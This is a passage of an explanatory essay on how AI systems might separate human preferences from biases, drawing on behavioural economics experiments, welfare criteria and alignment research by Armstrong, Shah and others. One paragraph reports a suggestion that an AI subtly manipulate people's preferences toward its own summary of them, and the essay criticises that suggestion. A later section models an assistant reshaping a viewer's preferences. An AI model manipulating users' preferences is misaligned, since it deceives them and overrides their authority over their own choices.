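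The same choice appears in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022), which describes a machine that works with a simulated person and learns how steeply that person discounts future rewards. The designers set the undiscounted sum of rewards as the "objective" standard. In one case, the machine first tried the route that was best by this standard, and the person overrode it. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, meanwhile, lists hyperbolic discounting under "time preferences".

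Many experts would accept the narrower claim that it is a mistake to make a plan and then abandon it when nothing has changed. But in the gym example, that claim doesn't determine whether the mistake was buying the membership or staying at home.

A bias can also get onto a list for reasons that have little to do with whether it is a mistake. Malberg and colleagues began with the Cognitive Bias Codex, an infographic of 188 biases based on Wikipedia's list. They ranked these by how many management publications mentioned them and took the top 30, replacing a few that they could not test or that duplicated others. This is a sensible way to find biases that interest managers, but it also brought in reactance, the tendency to resist pressure. In their test, someone shows this bias if they plan to do more of something after being told "you have to stop it" than after a gentler request. Some people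 who respond like this are being childish, but others may care about making their own decisions.

Even a perfect consensus among experts would be about people in general. Suppose two people both refuse the coin flip, and both give losses a weight of 2.25. One is relieved to have avoided a bet they would have hated losing, while the other is annoyed because they could easily have afforded the loss and they always lose their nerve. A bias family assigns both people the same number, so whether the designer treats that number as a bias or a preference, the method will be wrong about one of them.

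## The case for asking people what counts as a mistake

The person who is annoyed at refusing the coin flip behaves exactly like the person who is relieved, but an assistant could tell them apart by asking. The annoyed person would say that they lost their nerve and would rather not be like that. On this view, a bias is a tendency a person would rather not have, and the authority to call a choice a mistake belongs to the person who made it.

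Rohin Shah suggested something similar in a comment on the post in which Armstrong first argued that simplicity doesn't help. Shah gave two reasons for treating his biases as biases instead of as part of what he wanted. He would accept a well-designed modification of his mind that removed them, and a bias shows up across many situations in which a person wants quite different things. He didn't think asking people was a good solution as it stood, because when speech and behaviour disagree, behaviour may be the better guide to someone's values. But he thought something along these lines was important.

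Asking people what counts as a mistake could explain why experts cannot agree whether loss aversion is an error or a taste, since the answer may differ from person to person. The proposal also fits how people already talk about temptation. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished an addict who wishes that the craving did not move them from one who is content with it, although both take the drug. The proposal also offers a defence against the charge of paternalism. Supporters of "nudges", small changes in how a government or company presents options, often argue that these help people avoid choices they would themselves regard as mistakes. The same argument would apply to an assistant that sends the television viewer to the gym, if the viewer agrees that watching television is a mistake.

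### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong built this idea into a research agenda in 2019. Because behaviour cannot establish what people want, he looks for preferences in the comparisons people make in their heads. A "partial preference" compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor, and is weighted by how strongly the person feels. Armstrong acknowledges that "the universe does not compel us" to treat these mental comparisons as preferences, and that doing so is a normative assumption.

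Nobody has more than a few such comparisons in mind at once, so the method relies on what people would say if asked. Armstrong restricts the questions to short hypotheticals that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind, because a persistent questioner can create a preference where none existed.

Some of the answers will be preferences about preferences, such as "I want to be more generous" or "I would like to be free of bias". Armstrong calls these meta-preferences and uses them to raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Suppose the television viewer gives relaxing tonight a weight of 5 and being fit a weight of 3, so television wins. If the viewer strongly wishes to be less ruled by the mood of the moment, and this wish halves the weight of relaxing to 2.5, exercise wins. A vague wish that removes only a fifth of the weight leaves relaxing at 4, so television still wins.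 Each meta-preference may adjust only the preferences below it in an ordering, so a wish such as "I want simple values" cannot increase its own weight.

Asking the viewer lets them help decide what counts as a mistake, which no formula for present bias could do. It also lets people welcome a feeling in some situations and not in others, or want only some of it. Most people are glad to be afraid of fire, and many would like to lose their fear of flying. On a roller coaster, they don't want to be crippled by fear, but they don't want the ride to feel perfectly safe either.

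The designer must still decide, among other things, which questions are ordinary enough to ask, how far to discount answers about strange situations, and how to convert a wish into a change of weight. Armstrong hopes these choices won't matter much, because any reasonable way of combining someone's preferences should include their strong objections to disastrous outcomes. He put the chance that this route could lead to safe AI at 10% or a little more.

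He also foresaw that people might reject the result, since few would enjoy hearing from a machine what their true preferences are. He suggested that, if it were safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate their preferences towards its own summary of them. A commenter objected that anyone who found out would trust the machine less. The suggestion also undermines the reason for asking people, because their agreement can't confirm that the machine was right if the machine caused them to agree.

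### Speech is also behaviour

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post about simplicity, one participant argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem, because an acceptable explanation of a person should fit everything an observer knows, including what people say about themselves. For instance, someone might say that if they were more rational, they would be at the gym instead of watching television. They are then distinguishing what they want from the mistakes they make. The remark seems to rule out the greedy pair, in which the person has never made a mistake, and the indifferent pair, in which they want nothing. Physicists have no comparable self-reports to use as evidence.

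Armstrong replied that a remark is a speech act, and an observer has to decide whether it is true. The theorem applies to speech just as it applies to watching television. An indifferent planner can produce four evenings on the sofa and a complaint about each of them. In the greedy pair, the viewer wants both to watch television and to say that they ought to be exercising.

The strength of the remark as evidence depends on how likely people with each preference are to make it. Suppose that 60% of people who really want to exercise would make it, and that 20% of people who really want television would too, out of politeness or embarrassment. The remark then favours exercise by 3 to 1, and ten independent remarks of this kind favour it by 59,049 to 1. But if people who want television are just as keen to seem health-conscious, 60% of them will also make the remark, and even ten remarks will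 favour neither side. The observer can't learn these percentages by recording more remarks, because that would require already knowing what each speaker wanted.

It is still one of the more reasonable assumptions that people are mostly sincere. Davidson's argument for interpreting people charitably supports it, but works best for remarks about things the interpreter can also observe, such as boats and trains. A remark about what someone would want if they were more rational is harder to check, and the speaker often has a reason to want it believed.

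### The Allais problem

Economists have been asking people to judge their own choices since the 1950s, usually with a pair of problems devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. In one common version, someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Problem 1, risky option | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
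| Problem 2, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Problem 2, risky option | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes. Under the sure-thing principle, they should therefore not affect the choice. Without them the two problems are identical, so anyone who follows the principle takes the safe option in both or the risky option in both. But many people take the safe option in the first, where it guarantees a million dollars, and the risky option in the second.

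The American statistician Leonard Savage, who had made the principle a foundation of his theory of rational choice, did this when Allais showed him such problems in Paris in 1952. On reflection he changed his choice, and later wrote, "I have corrected an error." Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine how he convinced himself of this in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Allais thought there had been no error. In terms of planners and rewards, Savage attributed the pull of certainty to his planner, while Allais would have kept it in the reward function.

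In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to settle the dispute by experiment. They gave 29 people a version of the problems, showed each an argument for the position they had rejected, and asked them to choose again. Allais's pattern remained the most common. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. The economists Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the test with 147 people and real money.

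At first, 87 of their participants respected the sure-thing principle and 60 violated it. The 60 then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to respecting the principle. The 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them switched to violating it. The number of people violating the principle therefore rose only from 60 to 61. Before the arguments, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the reverse, which is to choose the risky option first and then the safe one. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the reverse, which nobody had argued for.

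The results also show how much an assistant could influence the verdict by choosing what to tell people. Suppose nobody changes their mind after reading an argument for what they already did. Then 119 of the 147 people (81%) would have ended up respecting the principle if everyone had read only Savage's argument, compared with 54 (37%) if everyone had read only Allais's. An assistant could show both arguments, but it would still have to decide how to present them and when someone had thought about them for long enough.

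### Endorsing a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided arguing with people by confronting them with their own earlier statements. They define a mistake as a violation of a rule that someone would not maintain once they understood the full implications of the rule and their choices. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

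1. They considered six standard rules of rational choice, illustrated with coloured circles. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. For each rule, they could let the experimenters apply it to lotteries they hadn't seen, or keep the decision for themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had selected to tempt people into breaking the rules.
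3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

About 85% of participants adopted each rule. Only about 10% adopted deliberately absurd opposites, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, so they were not just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them. When their lottery choices broke a rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

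The 47% who corrected their choices are good evidence for the endorsement view, because they recognised a mistake by a standard they had chosen themselves and had money at stake when they did so. But the 37% who kept both the rule and the choice that broke it are a problem for the view, because they endorsed two incompatible things. An observer also couldn't have guessed from people's behaviour which rules they accepted. People who adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who didn't adopt it broke it 24% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

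In a shorter online version, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule. They may have made more careless errors, or given in more easily when someone pointed out a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the revised choices are closer to what people want to express, because people had strictly more information when they made them. This is plausible, but it is still an assumption about whether to trust people's original or revised choices.

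Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure with hypothetical choices, breaking the rules into steps small enough to seem self-evident. According to Herweg and colleagues, people who saw a simple lottery and its multi-stage equivalent side by side revised their choices, on average, towards the standard rule. In the original abstract, Benjamin and colleagues described their procedure as a way to "disentangle preferences from mistakes", but in their 2021 revision they promised "a better measure of normatively relevant preferences". The later wording is easier to defend because it makes clear that someone has to say which preferences are relevant.

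### The same experiment with a different display

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd rules had made the standard ones look more attractive than they are, and that participants had not seen any good reason to break them. They removed the absurd rules and let people revisit all their choices, whether or not these conflicted with a rule. They also chose lotteries for which breaking a rule might make sense to someone who wanted to avoid regret, and displayed the outcomes so that this reason was easier to see:

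| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery A has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, and B has only a 58% chance, so A is better by a rule called first-order stochastic dominance. But the last column shows that someone who takes A has a 20% chance of getting nothing when B would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose B.

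With these changes, the share of people who adopted a rule ranged from about 40% to over 80%. Among the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, nearly 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and in the end did not endorse it. About 30% were mistakes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, by contrast, people who resolved a conflict by changing only one side gave up the lottery choice rather than the rule in 47 of 60 cases (78%). The figures are not strictly comparable, because the experiments used different lotteries, only partly overlapping sets of rules, and different ways of classifying the results. Still, whether a designer concluded that most violations are mistakes would depend on which experiment they relied on.

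Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the latter, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. They found no such evidence for stochastic dominance or for independence, the rule at stake in the Allais problem. They suggest this may be because people fail to recognise a violation of a complicated rule even when someone points it out.

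If that is right, someone who doesn't change their choice may stand by it or may not have understood the objection. A person who sticks with lottery B might be avoiding regret or might not have added up the percentages. An assistant that accepts their verdict may leave an arithmetic error in place. An assistant that sets the verdict aside until they understand the problem needs a test of understanding, and whoever writes the test regains some of the authority that the proposal was meant to give the chooser.

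### How verdicts vary

Armstrong and Mindermann collect other evidence that judgements of rationality are unstable. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about what was rational, and some contradicted their earlier assessment after hearing an argument. The values people state in surveys can change with the order of the questions. People are also partly blind to their own biases.

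Cultural differences are the weakest objection to the endorsement view. If each person decides what counts as a mistake in their own choices, an American and an Indian can both be right about their own lives. People's blindness to their own biases is a more serious objection, because they won't disown faults they can't see, and an assistant that relies on asking them will treat those faults as preferences.

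The effects of wording and order are worse still, because they lead one person to judge the same choice in several ways. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews many such effects. People think better of a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. After making a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more, especially if they were unsure beforehand. So the television viewer may approve of television more after an evening of watching it than on the way home from work.

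### A welfare criterion for inconsistent people

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 a way to judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices without guessing at hidden preferences. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options. The ancillary condition d covers anything that might affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are, such as the wording of a question or the time of day. C(X, d) is the set of options the person would be willing to choose in that situation, and G is the collection of situations that count as evidence about welfare. Then x is unambiguously better than y, written x P\* y, under this condition:

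x P\* y if and only if, for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

x P\* y means that the person never chooses y when x is available. As long as G includes a choice from every finite set of options, the ranking cannot be circular. Suppose a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a. When the person chooses among all three, they can't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But they have to choose something, so at least one of the three rankings must be false.

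The criterion's weakness is that it often gives no ranking. The person in the gym example chooses exercise when planning at home but chooses to leave at the gym door. Each option is sometimes chosen over the other, so neither is unambiguously better. Exercise becomes better if the designer removes decisions made at the door from G, and leaving becomes better if the designer removes those made at home instead. The person's choices are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends entirely on which decisions the designer excludes.

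Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding a choice when there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In their example, American visitors to London step in front of traffic because they look left. They know the cars come from the right and they don't want to be hit, so hardly anyone would object to excluding that choice. But the person at the gym door may understand perfectly well the effort exercise takes and the benefits it brings. To exclude their decision, a designer has to say that plans made in comfort should count for more than feelings at the moment of effort.

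Deciding what belongs in d also requires a judgement. If the viewer's tiredness is an ancillary condition, then exercising when tired and exercising when fresh are the same option, and the viewer's choices are inconsistent. If tiredness makes exercise a worse experience, they are different options and the choices are consistent. This is the familiar problem of whether to explain behaviour by a flaw in the planner or by the reward function.

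Researchers have run into the same problem with AI systems that can change what people want. Kanwal and Tran describe a criterion by Carroll and colleagues that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under all the reward functions in question. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect the criterion would often recommend it.

### When the assistant influences the answer

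Kanwal and Tran think that an assistant should not try to avoid influencing people's preferences, because any system that people use for long enough will do so. They propose regulating the influence instead. In their model, a person's preferences θ and beliefs b change over time in response to what the system does and how it presents things. The system should try to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

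- **Inner coherence.** It should not stir up lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should approve, at the end, of how things went.
- **Bounded influence.** It should not change their preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

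Reflective endorsement has a simple form. Let τ be everything that happens up to time T, and let D(τ; θ_T) measure how dissatisfied the person is with it, judged by the preferences they have at time T. The system may follow a policy only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

Suppose an assistant spends six months with the present-biased television viewer, for whom exercise is worth 0.5 more than television overall. It could encourage them to exercise until they love it and value it 2 more than television. Or it could recommend increasingly gripping series until they value television 1 more than exercise. Either way, their inner conflict is gone, and they may look back with complete satisfaction.

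The limit on influence doesn't distinguish between the two plans either. It compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under a baseline policy, and adds up the distance over time. If the viewer's preferences would not have changed without the assistant, both plans move them by 1.5 in total, and if they do so at the same pace, both use the same amount of the permitted influence. The assistant need not have told the viewer anything false. Only the empowerment constraint might favour the gym, because a fit person can do more things, and it applies only if the assistant is unsure of the viewer's preferences.

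Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that we can't tell from behaviour whether such a change was legitimate. They imagine an agent that can override a person's policy and make them pursue a new goal. Everything the person then does, including later approving of the change, fits two explanations. They may still be rational and now want the new thing, or they may want what they always wanted and be forced by the agent to act against it.

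The choice of T also matters. On Sunday the viewer may regret a week of television, but in old age they may remember it fondly. According to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, as reported by Kanwal and Tran, existing methods already favour particular moments. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people have when they give demonstrations, reinforcement learning from human feedback their judgements after an interaction, and recommender systems whatever engages people at the time.

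Kanwal and Tran present their five constraints as one possible set, and say that designers need further normative commitments about which changes in a person's preferences are improvements. The baseline is one of those commitments. For many systems it might be minimal intervention, but for an educational one they suggest a comparison with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. In those cases a designer may want to change the person's verdict, and so needs some other reason to think the new verdict is better.

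## The case against looking for preferences beneath the mistakes

A designer who relies on near-rationality, simplicity, a list of biases or people's own verdicts is looking for the right planner-reward pair. That search makes sense only if the person has a reward function that their mistakes hide. Some economists and philosophers think people often have no complete, consistent preferences underneath their errors. If so, the television viewer may have no settled ranking of a quiet evening and an hour at the gym for any of these assumptions to reveal.

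Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, direct this argument at economists who measure the welfare of people whose choices are inconsistent. Preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, means working out what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning, then treating that choice as the measure of their welfare. Joint bias learning does much the same thing with an algorithm.

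They begin with an experiment on coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Some students received a mug and said how much money they would take to give it up, and their median answer was $7.12. Others chose between a mug and various sums of money, and valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, so it is hard to see why the wording should double the value. But an economist cannot tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

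Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If energy companies sell the same product at different prices and a customer picks a more expensive offer, an economist can safely assume that the customer would rather have paid less. The economist can rank the offers by price without knowing the customer's tastes, but has no similar way to rank a mug against $5.

### The inner rational agent

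To purify someone's preferences, an economist has to assume that the person has complete and consistent ones. Infante and colleagues say this means picturing an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but the shell distorts its information and interferes with its decisions. In a model made up of a planner and a reward function, the agent supplies the reward function and the shell accounts for the planner's faults. Economists have described the shell in detail, but they have not explained how the agent reasons or where its preferences come from.

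Infante and colleagues object to identifying the agent with slow, reflective thinking and the shell with fast, automatic thinking. They argue that the reflective system evolved later, as an addition to the automatic one, and may be good at helping with difficult problems without having a full set of preferences of its own.

Infante and colleagues test this picture with an example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. Customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever food is most prominent. One customer, Joe, takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Sunstein and Thaler would judge Joe's welfare by what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but otherwise shares Joe's feelings, and ask whether SuperReasoner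 would choose the same food however the cake and fruit were arranged.

He might not. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If a formula combined enjoyment and health into one score, he could calculate that score, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula must exist. Without one, he cannot say which food is better. He still feels drawn to the one at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. If a rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and the cafeteria could learn nothing about Joe from it.

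The example shows that a person who makes no errors of reasoning may still have no preference between two options. Infante and colleagues stipulate that the value of cake relative to fruit is undetermined, so the example is not evidence of how often this happens. Their stipulation is more plausible for dessert than for the student who keeps missing deadlines.

### Correcting a choice that contains no slip

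One method that Infante and colleagues criticise closely resembles learning with a bias family. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient earlier answered hypothetical questions about risky treatments, but the answers are inconsistent. The doctor fits a model in which people give extra weight to losses and misjudge probabilities, then resets the parameters for both biases to the values expected utility theory requires. If the model gave losses a weight of 2.25, as for the person who refused the $110 coin flip, the doctor would reset the weight to 1.

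The same method would correct people who follow Allais's pattern. In his first problem, the risky option reduces the chance of winning at least $1 million from 100% to 99%. In the second, it reduces the chance from 11% to 10%. Suppose w(p) is the weight a person gives to a probability p. Allais's pattern can arise if

w(1.00) − w(0.99) is sufficiently greater than w(0.11) − w(0.10)

With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula and estimates, the left side is about 0.088 and the right side about 0.009, so losing one percentage point matters about ten times as much when it removes certainty. Purification replaces w(p) with p, which makes both sides 0.01 and eliminates the pattern.

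Infante and colleagues ask where the person went wrong. The experimenter has just told the person that the chance of getting nothing is 1%, and the person would presumably say 1% if asked. They would have made a mistake if they had been trying to calculate expected utility and had used the wrong probabilities, but hardly anyone chooses that way. Expected utility theory roughly describes people's choices, and a departure from it is not evidence that they made an error in a calculation they never attempted.

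Asking people for their own verdict faces a related objection. Savage considered a third choice, between a certain prize and a 10-to-1 chance of one five times larger, which helped him decide that he had made an error. He felt sure that he preferred the certain prize and used that to settle the other two problems. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but at first the third choice only gave him another inclination, which conflicted with one of the others, and he could have trusted a different one. His reflection produced preferences he was willing to accept, but this is only weak evidence that he had held them all along.

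A doctor may still have to choose a treatment for a patient who has no consistent underlying preference. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists should use the term "regularisation" for tidying data to fit a model. An economist whose model gives every worker one home must pick an address for someone who has two, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. A designer could likewise use the result of a bias-learning algorithm while admitting that the reward function is partly the designer's construction. The code would be the same, but the designer could no longer defend an unwelcome decision by saying that it was what the person truly wanted.

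Defenders of purification have replied that it does not need an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that Hausman's own position is milder than the one under attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases its defence on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. An economist can then hold preferences to a standard of coherence without imagining a perfect reasoner inside anyone's head. This answers the psychological objection, but a standard of coherence gives no reason to favour $7.12 over $3.12, because a person who consistently gave either answer would be coherent.

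### Keeping economics to choices

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer would also stop looking for hidden preferences, but for nearly the opposite reason. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) defends standard economics against critics who want it to use evidence from psychology and neuroscience. They hold that an economic theory's content is its predictions about choices. On their account, one option is better for someone than another if and only if that person would choose it over the other, so welfare is "synonymous with choice behavior".

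By this definition, the television viewer is better off watching television on every evening they choose it. The result resembles the greedy degenerate pair, in which nobody ever makes a mistake. Gul and Pesendorfer can accept it because they are deciding how economists should use the word "welfare" and do not claim to have found the viewer's deepest wishes. An assistant that acted on the definition would also have to assume that it ought to promote welfare in this sense, and that assumption cannot be justified from the record of choices.

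Infante and colleagues, by contrast, want economists to take more account of psychology, and they do not say that whatever people choose is better for them. They point to Sugden's "opportunity criterion", which values people's freedom to choose without referring to any preferences behind their choices. Joe might know that his choice of dessert depends on the layout of the counter and still want the cafeteria to let him have whichever one he picks.

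*How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* (Schipper, 2009) argues that even standard economists rely on more than choices when they judge welfare. Suppose a sealed box selects x over y. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, whatever is inside is better off with x. If someone opened the box and found a machine, most economists would withdraw that claim. They could not have detected the machine from any finite set of choices, because for any list of human choices one can build a machine that looks up each problem and prints the recorded answer. Such a machine is a physical version of the indifferent planner, since it matches the person's behaviour without wanting anything.

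Schipper adds a theorem for readers who would grant welfare to some machines. For any consistent list of axioms about choice, no general procedure can decide for every machine whether its choices satisfy them. The proof constructs a machine that first runs some other program and, if that program stops, chooses according to the axioms. Deciding whether the new machine satisfies the axioms would reveal whether the program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do that for every program. The lookup machine matters more in practice than this theorem. It shows that an observer needs to know something about how a chooser works before saying that a choice is good for it.

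### Norms for an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors expect to find reasons and values behind people's choices instead of a finished ranking of the options. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, then weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. The television viewer might judge that television is more restful and exercise is healthier, and only then work out whether rest or health matters more tonight.

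Sometimes the second stage fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. A single reward function cannot represent that state, because it always assigns one option a higher value or both exactly the same value.

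The three-stage model describes people more fully, but it also gives an observer more ways to explain a mistake. The viewer may misjudge how restful television is, give rest too much weight, or weigh everything correctly and still fail to get off the sofa. If a person's behaviour is not enough to separate their planner from their reward function, it will not be enough to separate the three stages either.

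Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond by proposing a different aim for AI systems. A system with a particular job should follow the norms appropriate to that job, and a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what people want and recognises that some choices have no best answer. It respects the values behind a request and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, and may refuse requests that would harm them. They argue that the people affected by AI systems should negotiate these norms.

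They argue that developers already work this way to some extent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater may enjoy a rude answer and still mark it down. The fitted reward function then describes a standard for answers, and nobody needs to believe that this standard exists in a rater's head.

This avoids having to recover a complete reward function for each user, but the assistant still has to identify mistakes. When someone angry asks for help in hurting another person, the good assistant might dissuade them from "acting against their better nature". To do so, it has to treat the values they hold when calm as more truly theirs than the request they make when angry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want assistants to estimate users' goals, and they hope that resource rationality will avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's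 problem. Their proposal therefore keeps the near-rationality assumption and uses norms to govern what the assistant does with its estimates.

### What the other side concedes

The people who argued over whether favoring simplicity was a way to find the right planner-reward pair accept much of this criticism. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that the division into planner and reward is a stance people adopt, like Dennett's, and not a natural fact about the world. Shah doubts that people carry a reward in their heads, and Kokotajlo expects disputes over which parts of a mind an AI should be faithful to.

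The project still has a point despite these concessions. In his research agenda, Armstrong constructs a person's preferences using normative assumptions that he states, which is close to what Infante and colleagues call regularisation. Their criticism applies most strongly to a designer who presents the constructed preferences as a discovery.

### An assistant that asks

Shah told Filan that he began the project because he thought a superintelligent system would act as if it were maximising some utility function, so researchers had to give it the right one. By the time of the interview he no longer accepted that reasoning. He was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and he would not bet on his own paper mattering for the alignment of very capable AI.

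Shah had come to prefer an assistant that is trying to help and knows that it may have misunderstood. If asked to design a city, it might read about urban planning, study earlier plans and survey the future residents. It would also check in from time to time with the person who asked, explain its choices and change them if that person objected. It would get much less than a fifth of its information from watching people and inferring their goals. Shah compared this with how two colleagues redesigned his newsletter after he mentioned that it could look nicer. They occasionally sent him plans, and he approved them.

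Shah thinks that assistance games capture much of this behaviour mathematically. In such a game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to observe the person and to ask questions as they become relevant, instead of all at the start.

Learning biases still has a place in this programme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, lists learning the biases of human raters as one of several options for coping with their errors. Shah had told Filan that an assistant must account for human biases "at some point", though he thought it less important to learn them by the method in his earlier paper.

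Shah gave the example of a person eating cake. An assistant that assumed perfect rationality might infer that the person does not care about their health. Shah wanted it to consider that the person had given in to a short-term preference and would, on reflection, endorse living longer. Filan objected that people can value a long life and still eat some cake, and that the same person probably wears a seat belt. Shah agreed about the cake, but pointed out that an assistant that assumed perfect rationality could also explain the seat belt, by inferring that the person minds dying in a crash but not dying from illness caused by eating cake.

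An assistant that ever questions a request faces the same problem. Suppose the television viewer asks for another episode, and the assistant can either play it or first ask whether they meant to go to the gym. Let q be the probability that the request is a mistake. If it is, exercise would be worth 0.5 more to the viewer, and being asked annoys them by 0.1. If the viewer always answers correctly, the assistant should ask when

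q × 0.5 > 0.1

which means when q is above 0.2. An assistant that treats every request as correct has q = 0 and never asks. The viewer's past evenings cannot determine q, so the designer has to supply some view about which requests are likely to be errors before the assistant can ask its first question.

Deferring to the viewer's answer requires another judgement. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the viewer would be better off at the gym, and the viewer refuses to go. Tired people often refuse things that would be good for them, so the assistant might expect a refusal 60% of the time if the gym is better and 90% if it is not. The refusal then lowers the odds in favour of the gym from 9:1 to 6:1, which leaves the assistant about 86% sure. If it maximised its estimate of the viewer's reward, it would keep pressing the viewer to go. A designer can instead require it to accept a refusal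 whatever it believes, and there are good reasons to do so, including respect for the viewer's authority over their own evening. But that requirement is a normative assumption that the assistant did not learn from the viewer's behaviour.

Asking the viewer reduces how much the designer has to assume. The assistant needs only a rough idea of when a request might be wrong, and it can ignore most of the viewer's life. If q is too high, the viewer has to answer an unnecessary question, which is much better than having a machine cancel their television subscription because it classified it as a bias. The viewer can also complain, and the designer can then lower q.

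The assumptions are harder to notice when they are settings in an assistant that appears only to follow instructions. Someone has to decide whether Sunday's plan or Tuesday's refusal counts as the instruction, and whether silence means consent. If the assistant asks "cake or fruit?" and a person like Joe takes whichever comes first, the assistant determines his choice by how it orders the options, even if it then does exactly what he says.

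## Whether more evidence can replace the assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits how far better data can replace assumptions about people, because it applies even to an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. That includes the plans they would make a week ahead and their reactions to any experiment. The theorem does not apply to an observer who knows from some other source what the person wants, or who can see how their mind produces the behaviour. Once a designer has made a few assumptions, new behavioural data can rule out explanations that the old data could not.

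### Paying people in lottery tickets

The most direct approach is to watch people pursue something the observer already knows they want. Shah and colleagues tried this on simulated people by telling their algorithm the rewards for some of the tasks. Shah told Filan that he had expected this to help much more than starting from the assumption that people are nearly rational, because it gave the algorithm "some sort of ground truth about the biases". He was surprised that it did only a little better on average.

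With real people, an experimenter has to find out the rewards somehow. Paying cash fixes the amount of money but not its value, since a second €1,000 may matter less to someone than the first. Filan described a method from microeconomic studies, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. Suppose each ticket has a 1% chance of winning a prize worth V to the person, and losing is worth nothing. Someone who maximises expected utility then values n tickets at

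n × 0.01 × V

so two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, however the person feels about money. The experimenter has to assume that the person would rather have a ticket than nothing. (Filan noted a practical limit: someone who holds every ticket has already won, and has no use for more.)

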